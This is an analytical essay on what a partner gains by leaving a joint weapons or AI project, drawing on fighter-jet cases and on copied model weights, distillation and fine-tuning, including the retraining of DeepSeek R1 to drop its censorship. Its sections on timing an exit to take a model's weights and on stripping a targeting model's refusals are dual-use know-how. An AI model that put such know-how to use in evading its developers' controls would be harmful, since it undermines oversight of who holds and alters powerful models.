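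France must have gained something by avoiding the disputes. It got the carrier jet it wanted and could sell it without asking four other governments. The first export order, from Egypt, came only in 2015, thirty years after the split, but by mid-2026 foreign customers accounted for 323 of the 533 Rafales ordered, according to Barone. Dassault carried part of the risk. Trappier recalled in July that the company had once advanced about a quarter of the research and development money, relying on government assurances, and had "lost" it when the state didn't fully honor them.

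France is the best evidence that leaving a joint aircraft project can be cheap, but its case is rather unusual. It left when the project was still only requirements on paper, and it hardly needed partners to build the aircraft.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey was much more deeply involved when it was forced out of the American-led F-35 program. It had joined in 2002, planned to buy 100 jets and, by its own count, had paid about $1.4 billion. Its companies made parts of the fuselage, landing gear and engine. Then it bought a Russian air defense system, the S-400. The United States feared that the S-400's radars would collect data on how to detect the F-35, and expelled Turkey in July 2019, a few days after the first S-400 parts arrived.

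On the day of the announcement, Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts and stood to lose about $9 billion in work over the life of the program. She said finding and preparing other suppliers would cost the United States $500–600 million. Lockheed Martin kept using some Turkish parts until 2022 because replacements take a long time to qualify. In 2020 the US Air Force bought eight of the jets built for Turkey.

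The side that stayed also lost money and time, though far less than Turkey did. A partner with a work-share has some leverage because the others can't replace it immediately. Replacing Turkey's work took half a billion dollars and three awkward years, but in a program worth hundreds of billions, that wasn't nearly enough to protect Turkey's place.

When the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019, Turkey kept its factories and machinists but got none of the jets. It had worked on the F-35 for 17 years and knew how to make several hundred of its parts, but that was not enough to build the aircraft. For its own fighter, the Kaan, it had to create a design and a supply chain. The Kaan flew in February 2024 with two American F110 engines, the type used in many F-16s, so the United States could still delay the F-35's replacement by withholding export licenses. In September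 2025 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, complained that licenses for more of those engines were stuck in Congress.

### Indonesia and the KF-21

Indonesia agreed to pay about 20% of the development cost of South Korea's KF-21 fighter, roughly 1.6 trillion of 8.1 trillion won. In return, it would receive a prototype, technology, and the right to build 48 jets in Indonesia. It soon fell behind on payments. In 2024 it offered to pay 600 billion won instead and receive correspondingly less technology, and South Korea accepted. The two governments signed the revised terms in June 2025, when the KF-21 had been flying for almost three years.

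This partial exit was cheap for Indonesia because it had not paid for much of what it was giving up. South Korea had to find about 1 trillion won elsewhere, but it had always led the design and built the aircraft, so the program went on without serious delay. A junior partner that contributes mostly money can leave more easily than Turkey could, but it also takes less with it.

In early 2024 South Korean officials disclosed that Indonesian engineers working at the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries, were under investigation for allegedly trying to take project files, reportedly several thousand, out on USB drives. Investigators said early on that they had found no major military secrets in the files, and prosecutors closed the case in 2025 without a trial. Indonesia probably could not have done much with the files, because its state aircraft company builds transport aircraft and has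 never designed a fighter. Since 2022 Indonesia has ordered 42 Rafales from France and 48 Kaans from Turkey, two countries that had to continue without their partners.

### The J-11, the nearest thing to a fork

China's J-11 is an example of a fighter built by a country that had the drawings, the production line and a large aircraft industry. China was a customer for Russia's Su-27, not a partner in designing it, and received its first ones in 1992. A few years later it bought a license, reportedly for $2.5 billion, to assemble 200 more from Russian kits in Shenyang as the J-11. Russia did not share the technology for making the engine and radar.

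China stopped ordering kits in the mid-2000s, after about 100 aircraft, telling Russia that the licensed version no longer met its needs. Shenyang was meanwhile preparing the J-11B, in effect a fork of the Su-27, with much the same airframe but Chinese radar, electronics and missiles. Russia considered this a breach of the license and complained for years.

Shenyang had little trouble with the airframe but more with the engine. Chinese engineers had been working on a comparable engine, the WS-10, since the 1980s, but early examples wore out quickly and sometimes failed. Shenyang therefore fitted the first batches of the J-11B with the Russian AL-31F instead, and switched to the WS-10 from about 2010. The J-10, which has only one engine and is lost if it fails, kept using Russian engines until nearly 2020, as did China's stealth fighter, the J-20. The J-11B thus depended on Russian engines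 for a few years after the fork, while the Chinese fighter force as a whole depended on them for about fifteen.

A turbine blade is hard to copy from a drawing. It spins in gas hotter than the melting point of its metal, and survives because the manufacturer grew it as a single crystal, with fine air channels inside and a ceramic coating outside. An engineer can measure the shape and analyse the alloy, but learning the casting temperatures, the cooling rate and the signs that a batch will crack after 300 hours takes years of failed attempts. China overhauled AL-31F engines, so it knew what they looked like inside. In 2016 it merged its engine makers into one state company with 96,000 employees and 50 billion yuan in capital, about $7.5 billion. That capital was three times the reported price of the whole Su-27 license, and didn't include China's earlier spending on engines.

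Russia was also a forgiving licensor. It was angry, but it needed the money, so it kept selling China engines and in 2015 sold it 24 of the newer Su-35. A less forgiving former partner, or one with other customers, could have grounded much of the copy's fleet by refusing to sell spare engines.

### Why stolen designs rarely yield equal weapons

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that latecomers gain less than many scholars had assumed from copying what the leader paid to invent. The assumption was roughly true a century ago, they say, but has become less so as weapons have become more complex.

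They give two reasons why weapons have become harder to copy. First, a modern weapon has far more parts, and each part affects the others. A fighter of the 1930s had hundreds of components, whereas a current one has about 300,000 and runs on millions of lines of code. An imitator that changes a part because it can't make the original may cause faults elsewhere, and has to find them all. Second, the knowledge needed to build a weapon is now spread across large organizations, in routines and experience that nobody has fully written down. An individual engineer could once understand most of a machine and explain it to a new employer. Now an imitator needs its own laboratories, suppliers and skilled people before it can use what it steals, and those cost almost as much as inventing the weapon would.

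Gilli and Gilli test this by comparing two rising powers. Imperial Germany built equivalents of HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, within a few years. China has struggled much more to match the American F-22, although it had more foreign help, a globalized economy and extensive espionage. A Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal data on the F-22, the F-35 and a transport aircraft. Gilli and Gilli conclude that China's J-20 fighter still fell well short of the F-22 in stealth and engines.

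Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh criticized the article in letters to the same journal later in 2019, and there are at least three reasons to doubt how far its argument applies.

Two cases are too few to establish a general law. Battleships and stealth fighters differ in much besides complexity, and China may never have wanted an aircraft like the F-22. The J-20 is larger and was apparently designed for long distances over the Pacific, so some of what looks like a shortfall may reflect different priorities.

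Equality may also be the wrong standard. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan's Chinese-built J-10s shot down at least one Indian Rafale in May 2025. The J-10 isn't generally thought to be the better aircraft, but it carried a very long-range missile and had good support from the ground. An outvoted state wants something that works against its particular enemy, and may not care whether an expert would rank it second.

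The argument, which the paper's title qualifies with "yet", has also weakened in the seven years since publication. China now powers the J-20 with its own engines, has built several hundred of them, and in December 2024 flew two new tailless combat aircraft that don't look like copies of any existing design. Copying the Su-27 didn't make China an equal, but it gave Shenyang a modern production line and a family of later aircraft to learn on while others worked on the engines.

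Gilli and Gilli could fairly reply that this supports them, because China caught up by spending heavily for thirty years to build an enormous industry, and the stolen files were a minor part of that. Their claim that copying is expensive still holds, but their prediction that copiers stay behind looks weaker. For a partner considering an exit, the expense matters most, because few partners have China's budget or patience.

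### Cheap drawings and cheap early exits

| Partner and date | Money already in | What it kept | What it had to rebuild or replace | Time to a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Eurofighter, 1985 | Cost of studies | Its own demonstrator and a complete industry | Nothing, but it paid for all further development | 16 years for the navy, 21 for the air force |
| Germany, FCAS, 2026 | A share of €3–4 billion | Studies and parts of the engine, sensor and network work | Partners, official structures and the aircraft design | 2035 with GCAP, early 2040s otherwise |
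| Turkey, F-35, 2019 | About $1.4 billion | Factories and skills for some 900 parts | A complete fighter | First flight of the Kaan after 5 years |
| Indonesia, KF-21, 2025 (reduced share) | Up to 600 billion won | A smaller package of technology | The fighters themselves, which it buys abroad | None of its own |
| China, J-11, mid-2000s | License reportedly worth $2.5 billion | Airframe drawings and an assembly line | Engine, radar and electronics | About 5 years for its own engine in the J-11B |

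Learning to make the difficult components reliably and fit them together took time and money. A lack of drawings did not hold any of these countries back for long. China had drawings for the airframe but was still buying engines years later, and Turkey had drawings for its 900 parts. France could leave twice because it already had the manufacturing ability before it joined.

Leaving early was also much cheaper than leaving late. France wrote off some studies in 1985. The FCAS partners wrote off a few percent of the budget because they stopped at the end of a contract phase, just before the demonstrator would have committed them to much more. Turkey left during production and lost its payments, its orders and billions in future work. Indonesia is an apparent exception because it had kept its costs down by not paying. But a partner that leaves early can still lose years. Germany spent nine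 years on FCAS while its Eurofighters aged.

Five cases aren't many, and they differ in more than timing. Turkey's exit was a punishment, and a negotiated exit might have cost less. But there is reason to expect the pattern, because as an aircraft program advances, each partner closes off alternatives, builds specialised factories, and comes to depend on the others for parts.

A partner that leaves early also has almost nothing to take with it. By the time a joint aircraft is worth copying, the partner has already spent its money and needs the other partners' factories to keep the aircraft flying. China came closest to avoiding this problem, but it had to keep buying engines from the country whose aircraft it had copied. In an AI project, the easiest time to leave could instead be just after the shared training run, when a partner with the weights can run the finished model on its own chips.

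## What a copied model is worth and how fast it ages

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, is a one-terabyte file. A link that carries ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy it in a little over 13 minutes. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model that anyone can download, has roughly 1.1 trillion weights. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and would take 37 minutes to copy. A partner that wanted to resume the training run would also need the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. Including it can make the file more than ten times larger, and copying would then take an afternoon.

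### What the model cost to make

Most published cost estimates cover only the final training run. Abecassis and colleagues start their projections from xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $480 million in hardware and electricity, and assume that the cost of the leading run multiplies by 2.4 every year. That gives $1.15 billion for 2026. They warn readers to treat the figures with caution, which is justified because the forecasts they cite differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, had expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

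Some frontier models took even less computation to train. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes post-training, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the biggest models, such as Fable 5, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

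Performing 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming an H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed for about 70 million hours at $2 an hour. This total is less than France paid for each Rafale, including the jet's share of development costs. Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the G7 countries outside the United States, which could perform the operations in about five weeks.

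This is a problem for the Forethought plan, which limits unapproved models to 10^27 operations. A country that left could train a model close to today's frontier with a tenth of that, so the plan would have to rely mainly on its oversight of what new models can do. backslashN drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that depend on counting chips.

But the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of its models. The rest went mainly to experiments. Final runs were also a small share at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, though companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments because they can see what worked for the leaders. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed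 about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though much of that will go to serving customers.

Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is so much higher because it covers building a whole organisation from nothing. Besides chips and staff, he includes $25 billion to buy European and Canadian AI companies, $25 billion to rent computing power until the project's own data centres are ready, $13 billion for energy, and $80 billion for what he calls a package of bribes, such as electricity subsidies, to keep the support of voters and industries.

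A partner that left with the weights would save little of this spending beyond the $3 billion for foreign AI agents and perhaps the cost of some early experiments, but it would save time. Leicht thinks his coalition might deploy its first frontier model within two years of starting, while the departing partner would have one on the first day.

### What the file leaves out

Without the training code, a leaver can run and adjust the model, but to train a new one it has to write its own software, which must run on many thousands of chips and cope with one failing every few hours. Without the training data, it also has to collect and clean trillions of words again. Abecassis and colleagues say most of the necessary data is on the public internet, and that the expensive part is expert labels, which companies usually keep private. A leaver without the records of failed experiments will repeat some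 of them at its own expense.

Developers think this knowledge is valuable. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the deletions were hard even to describe without revealing that information.

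Two servers can run one copy of the model, but a government needs enough chips to run many copies at once. Suppose 500,000 civil servants each use 100,000 tokens a day, including both what the model reads and what it writes. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights per token, and each weight takes roughly two operations. If the work falls within an eight-hour day and the chips run at 15% of their top speed, the country needs around 1,300 H100s. That is a large purchase, but a medium-sized state could easily afford it. AI agents that work on their own all day use far more tokens, so a civil service that used many of them could need a hundred times as many chips.

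Training successors takes far more computing power still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. This is more than Abecassis and colleagues counted in the whole United States that October, presumably because their source listed only identifiable clusters. Their estimates of each region's share are probably more reliable than their totals. They put about 75% of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. Renting computing power is possible but expensive. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use a single cluster.

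### How a frozen copy ages

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how a copied model ages if nobody improves it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind.

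By this measure, any frozen model falls a day further behind every day, even if nobody releases anything better. The scores are a better guide to what the owner is missing. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Ergo scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Suppose a government had obtained a copy of the weights of Fable 5, the model that Washington cut off in June, on the day the model was released. It would have held one of the best models in the world, but less than five months later it could have downloaded one that was better by these scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for free. Open models therefore limit how long a copy is worth having, at least for a government willing to use a Chinese model, and for as long as companies keep releasing them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push for an end to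 such releases once open models become dangerous enough.

Other measurements of the gap are less flattering to open models:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model on a broad index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average since January on its own broad index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |
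| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, eight of them private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more accurate. All these figures leave out models that companies have trained but not released, which a member of a joint project might have access to.

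### How far behind a leaver would fall

The developers of open models keep training new ones, and a country that left a joint project would probably try to do the same with fewer chips. The simple formula below gives a rough idea of how far behind the country would be, as an illustration and not a forecast.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so that doubling either has the same effect. Suppose the project's effective compute grows G-fold a year, and the leaver uses equally good methods but has only a share *s* of the project's computing power. The leaver can then do today what the project could do some time ago, when its effective compute was *s* times what it is now. If that was L years ago, then G^L = 1/*s*, which gives

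L = ln(1/*s*) / ln(G).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate (G = 6), a leaver with half the project's computing power would be about 5 months behind, one with a fifth about 11 months, and one with a fifteenth about 18 months. China has a fifth of America's AI computing power, and the EU has a fifteenth.

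| Leaver's computing power relative to the project's | G = 3 | G = 6 | G = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1/5 | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1/15 | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |

A G of six counts only better methods. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grew at that rate, G would be 15. Kaplan's figures suggest that they haven't grown that fast, at least at Anthropic, whose chief scientist attributes the modest size of its runs to rapid progress in algorithms. But G may be rising for another reason. Radar Digital cites an estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in previous years. Scores on tests of what the models can do haven't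 improved correspondingly faster, and researchers disagree about why.

Faster progress doesn't really help the leaver, even though it shortens the lag in months. The leaver has a fifth of the project's effective compute in every column of the second row, and each month of lag represents more progress when progress is faster.

The formula ignores the leaver's copy, which at first is better than anything the leaver could train alone. With a fifth of the computing power and G = 6, the leaver could not train a better model for about 11 months. Its lag would grow from zero to 11 months over that time, then stay there. The copy mostly gives the leaver a good model to use for about the first year.

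All of this assumes that the leaver keeps up in methods. If its effective compute grew only threefold a year while the project's grew sixfold, it would take about 18 months rather than 11 to build a model better than the copy, and would then fall nearly 5 months further behind every year. Five years after the exit, it would be almost three years behind. If it learned nothing new, it would again fall another day behind every day. Having fewer chips causes a lag of a few months, which is tolerable for many purposes, but falling behind in methods soon causes a longer one.

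Some techniques also work better with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to describe a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows steadily in between, a leaver whose runs are a fifth of the size gets about a sixth less from it. That loss would hardly matter for one technique, but a frontier model combines many.

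The formula may also overstate how far followers lag. China has about a fifth of America's computing power, which by the formula would put it 11 months behind. Yet its best open model is 3 months behind on Raschka's index and perhaps 8–10 months behind on tests that developers haven't seen. The comparison is crude because countries aren't companies, but followers seem to do better than their computing power would suggest, probably because they learn from the leaders' products and publications.

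A country that leaves can also improve its copy instead of replacing it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. A country that can't afford a new pretraining run might therefore still get a year or more of improvement out of a copied base model. But reinforcement learning at this level is expensive too, and depends heavily on methods that companies keep secret.

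The partners who stay are also set back, because the leaver takes its chips. With G at 6, losing a partner with a fifth of the project's computing power would set the others back about six weeks, and losing one with a fifteenth would set them back two weeks. If the project split exactly in half, each side would be 5 months behind the undivided project and level with the other.

### Learning from someone else's model

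A country without the newest weights can narrow the gap by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This transfers much of the skill at a small fraction of the original cost, and requires only one or more user accounts.

American companies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an opinion piece that plainly favors Kimi, describes a campaign against it in the autumn of 2026, when three US security agencies got involved and Anthropic strengthened its defenses. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, denies that distillation explains its progress and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro settles the matter, because it came out after the new defenses were in place and nearly matched Claude Opus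 5.5 on a hard programming test. That doesn't quite settle it, since Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier, and such defenses don't block everything. Still, the result suggests that a competent follower can keep going when distillation gets harder.

A country that has left a joint project would most obviously want to distill the project's next model. The remaining partners could refuse it an account, though it might get access through a company in a member state. If they kept their best models for government use only, it would have nothing to distill, as Leicht points out about closed frontiers generally. A follower's progress also depends on how fast the leader moves. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distill.

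Some of what makes the best models good may be hard to learn from their answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. A joint project serving nine civil services would have much more of this feedback than one country on its own.

### When an old copy is enough

Many government tasks don't get harder over time. If a model can translate a tax form, summarise a medical file or answer questions about parking permits well enough this year, it can do so next year too, and the public won't notice that a better model exists. Interconnects predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation for much the same reason: paying for the best model is a waste once a cheap one can do the task. An old model doesn't know about new laws, but it can look them up,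 or its owner can fine-tune it on them.

Old copies are less useful in competition, where an opponent may have a newer model. A bank defending its network with a model from last spring may face an attacker using one from this autumn, and the 6–7 months by which open models trail in cybersecurity could decide whether the attack succeeds. Better models also help build better models, so a country that uses old ones for AI research falls behind faster.

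Military targeting, the subject of the vote that our imaginary country lost, is somewhere in between. Recognising a tank in a photograph is a fairly stable task, and an old model with good local data might do it well for years. But the enemy will learn to fool it. The former partners also have the same weights, so they, or anyone they gave or lost the file to, could test which disguises or misleading inputs work against the copy. Former partners would know a joint aircraft's weaknesses too, but they couldn't run a million trials against it overnight. The country would have to keep retraining its copy just to keep it unpredictable.

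### The tempting moment to leave

The best time for a partner to leave a model project is just after a training run ends. By then it has paid for the model, its copy compares better with rival models than it ever will again, and the next large bill hasn't arrived.

Suppose a training run takes nine months and a partner decides six months in to leave. If it leaves at once, it has helped pay for a model it won't get and has to use the previous one. If it waits three months, it can take the new one. With nine equal partners and Leicht's budget, each partner pays about $14 billion a year, so waiting costs about $3.5 billion, far less than building the same model alone. The partner therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet about its plans until the run is over, and the others have reason to be nervous around that time.

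Such moments come fairly often. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer every year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods become available before they finish. Epoch AI expected the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. An aircraft partner gets a comparable chance perhaps once in thirty years.

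Post-training gives the outvoted country another reason to time its exit carefully. If it left after pretraining but before post-training, it would have a base model with all its general knowledge and few of the refusals the country objected to, but it would miss much of the skill that separates o3 from GPT-4.5. If it waited for the finished model, it would get those skills but would have to remove the refusals.

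But improved versions come out quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September, and by early December Fable 5.2 was in the lead. If a joint project worked at that pace, a partner that left after one version would miss another within about three months, which would matter unless it was content with an old copy.

In a project without a central training run, such as the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry, there may be no such moment, because every site always has a recent copy and could leave on any day. In Tapestry's September 2026 tests, when the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. A site that left would stop merging altogether, so it would presumably lose more, although small tests are weak evidence about frontier models.

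No site waits for another beyond a set limit, so the project could continue after a site suddenly left, as it did after the dropped connection in the tests. The site that left can also keep training from the same point without a break.

The tests also showed a problem with unequal partners. The Indian site, which had more chips and a better connection than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of Australian updates, so it had in effect trained almost alone. The AI Alliance planned further tests with more sites for the autumn, partly to learn how often to merge updates when the sites' chips differ so much. Unless it finds a solution, the best-equipped partner, whose chips the others would miss most, will get the least from them and lose the least by leaving.

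## How far fine-tuning can change a copied model's values

A partner that leaves over the alignment target takes a copy trained to the target it voted against, so it has to retrain the copy. Some changes would take a small team a few weeks, while others may require going back to the base model.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it costs

Fine-tuning uses much the same procedure as pretraining, but with far less data. The training software gives the model an example, such as a question and the answer the owner wants. It calculates how probable the model made each word of that answer, and whether to increase or decrease each weight to make those words more probable. Then it adjusts each weight slightly. After a few thousand examples, the model gives similar answers to questions that weren't in the examples. The weights have hardly changed, so the model keeps most of the facts and skills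 it learned earlier.

The owner doesn't even have to change the original weights. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation leaves them alone and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. Only A and B change during training. With *d* = 8,000 and *r* = 16, they contain 256,000 numbers, compared with 64 million in W. A joint project could therefore send its members one large model and nine small national files.

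Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, so the cost for a given model depends on the amount of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model behind its reasoning model R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning set of 40,000 examples with 2,000 tokens each has 80 million, about one 185,000th as many. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, so one pass through the examples would take about $25 of chip time at $2 an hour for an H100. In practice the bill would be higher, because the first attempt rarely works and the training software keeps several extra numbers for every weight, which means the owner needs well over a hundred H100s at once. But the total is still more likely to be thousands of dollars than millions.

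A full round of post-training costs more, though still little next to pretraining. For a research model with 6.9 billion weights, AIgazine reports about $35,000 for pretraining and five hours on six of Nvidia's B200 chips for post-training. At $5 per chip-hour, the five hours would cost $150. (Frontier developers spend vastly more on post-training, mostly to teach skills.)

Good fine-tuning examples can easily cost more than the chips. If specialists spent 15 minutes on each of 40,000 answers, they would need 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Another model can draft the answers much faster, but they may then contain that model's opinions.

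Fine-tuning takes little text and computing power when it relies on what the model learned in pretraining. An owner can easily change the model's tone, its default language, and the subjects it declines to discuss. If the pretraining data included accounts of a war, the model can probably describe the war, and post-training largely determines whether it does. Teaching the model a language that barely appeared in the pretraining data takes far more text and computing power.

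### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. China requires developers to follow "core socialist values", and R1 refused many political questions or answered them with the official line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1 passed none of ten test questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in either Chinese or English. An earlier DeepSeek model had passed five in Chinese. R1 repeated Beijing's position in its reasoning as well as in its answers, so a filter on the finished answers can't have been the only cause. *R1dacted* (2025) also studied censorship in the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that censorship too.

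In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how the company made it. Experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a program to recognise text about them in several languages. It used the program to select 40,000 prompts, then discarded any that contained personal information. It produced a factual answer to each remaining prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

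Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, with people and AI models judging whether the answers were evasive or censored. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions. R1 1776 and GPT-4o censored none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5%. The retraining did little damage to R1's other skills. On three of four standard tests, the two versions' scores differed by a few tenths of a percent, and on a difficult mathematics contest R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%.

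eWeek gives an example of the difference. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, and warned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, calls the model "unbiased", but the company was judging its own work on topics it had trained the model to discuss. Perplexity also didn't disclose where its replacement answers came from, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* noted. The results therefore mainly show that R1 1776 answers these questions in a way Perplexity approves of. But an outvoted government would want its own version to give answers that the government approves of.

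#### What later checks found

A few months later, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refused topics without relying on a fixed list. They tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta, to reason like R1, and Perplexity had then retrained the result. Llama answered questions on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. DeepSeek's fine-tuning made the model refuse them, and Perplexity's fine-tuning made it answer them again.

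The refusals returned, however, when the researchers tested a compressed copy that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. It refused to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the full version refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full version but was supplying customers with the compressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

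Compressing a fine-tuned model can bring back some of its old behaviour, probably because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that rounding them can undo part of the change. A departing country with few chips would be tempted to compress its copy, since that halves the memory it needs. The outvoted country might test its targeting model in a data centre, install a compressed copy in its vehicles, and find that some of the old refusals have come back.

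A model can also stop refusing to answer without changing its position. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared two recent models with "uncensored" copies that volunteers altered. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, asked the originals and the copies to judge 22 pairs of statements, most of them about Taiwan, and scored the answers from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's.

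The altered copy of Qwen, a Chinese model, no longer refused any questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But its answers still described Taiwan as part of the People's Republic, in English and in both Chinese scripts. The volunteers had altered the model without training it on new answers. R1 1776 changed more, probably because Perplexity had trained it on thousands of new answers.

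The other model came from the American company Nvidia, and altering it changed its scores by at most 0.06, far less than changing the script did. The original Nvidia model gave "yes" a probability of 91% when Ko wrote the claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but 6% when the same sentence was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. The model may have picked up the difference from such text without anyone at Nvidia intending it, though Nvidia also used training data generated with Chinese models.

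Giving Qwen instructions was the most effective way to change its stated position. A four-sentence system prompt before each question raised the altered copy's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Ko has a side in the dispute and used heavily compressed models, but the contrast between scripts doesn't depend on which side is right. A government may hardly need to retrain its copy to change a short list of positions that it can write down.

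### Values move less than answers

A government can't write down everything it cares about. Its citizens will ask the model how to care for an elderly parent, or what to tell a daughter who wants to marry someone the family dislikes. The answers depend on assumptions about duty and independence that no list of sensitive topics would cover.

*Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on Indian languages gives a model such assumptions. It compared five models made for Indian users, which have 7 to 12 billion weights, to five general models (GPT-4o and four smaller ones). It used four tests, two of values and two of customs.

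The first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, which place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to one with self-expression. The researchers asked each model each question 100 times, with slightly different instructions. On the map, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was.

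The models were also tested on 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans tend to disagree. On a scale from −1 for fully American answers to +1 for fully Indian ones, every model that could be tested scored below zero. The Indian model Aryabhatta was closest to neutral, at −0.47. The Indian models also scored an average of 16 percentage points lower on 46 questions about Indian customs than on 20 about American customs. Their answers to questions about etiquette were no closer to Indian norms either.

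Some of the training may have made the models less accurate. Llama 2 answered 57% of the questions about Indian customs correctly, while two Indian models built on it scored 45% and 52%. Another Indian model scored 52%, up from 50% for Google's Gemma, on which it was built.

India's 1.4 billion people have no single set of values for a model to match. The developers of these small models mostly wanted them to work well in Indian languages, and much of the available training text is translated and may keep the assumptions of the original. The study shows that a model can learn a country's languages without learning its values. A government that deliberately trained for values, using good local material, might do better.

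#### Tapestry's attempt

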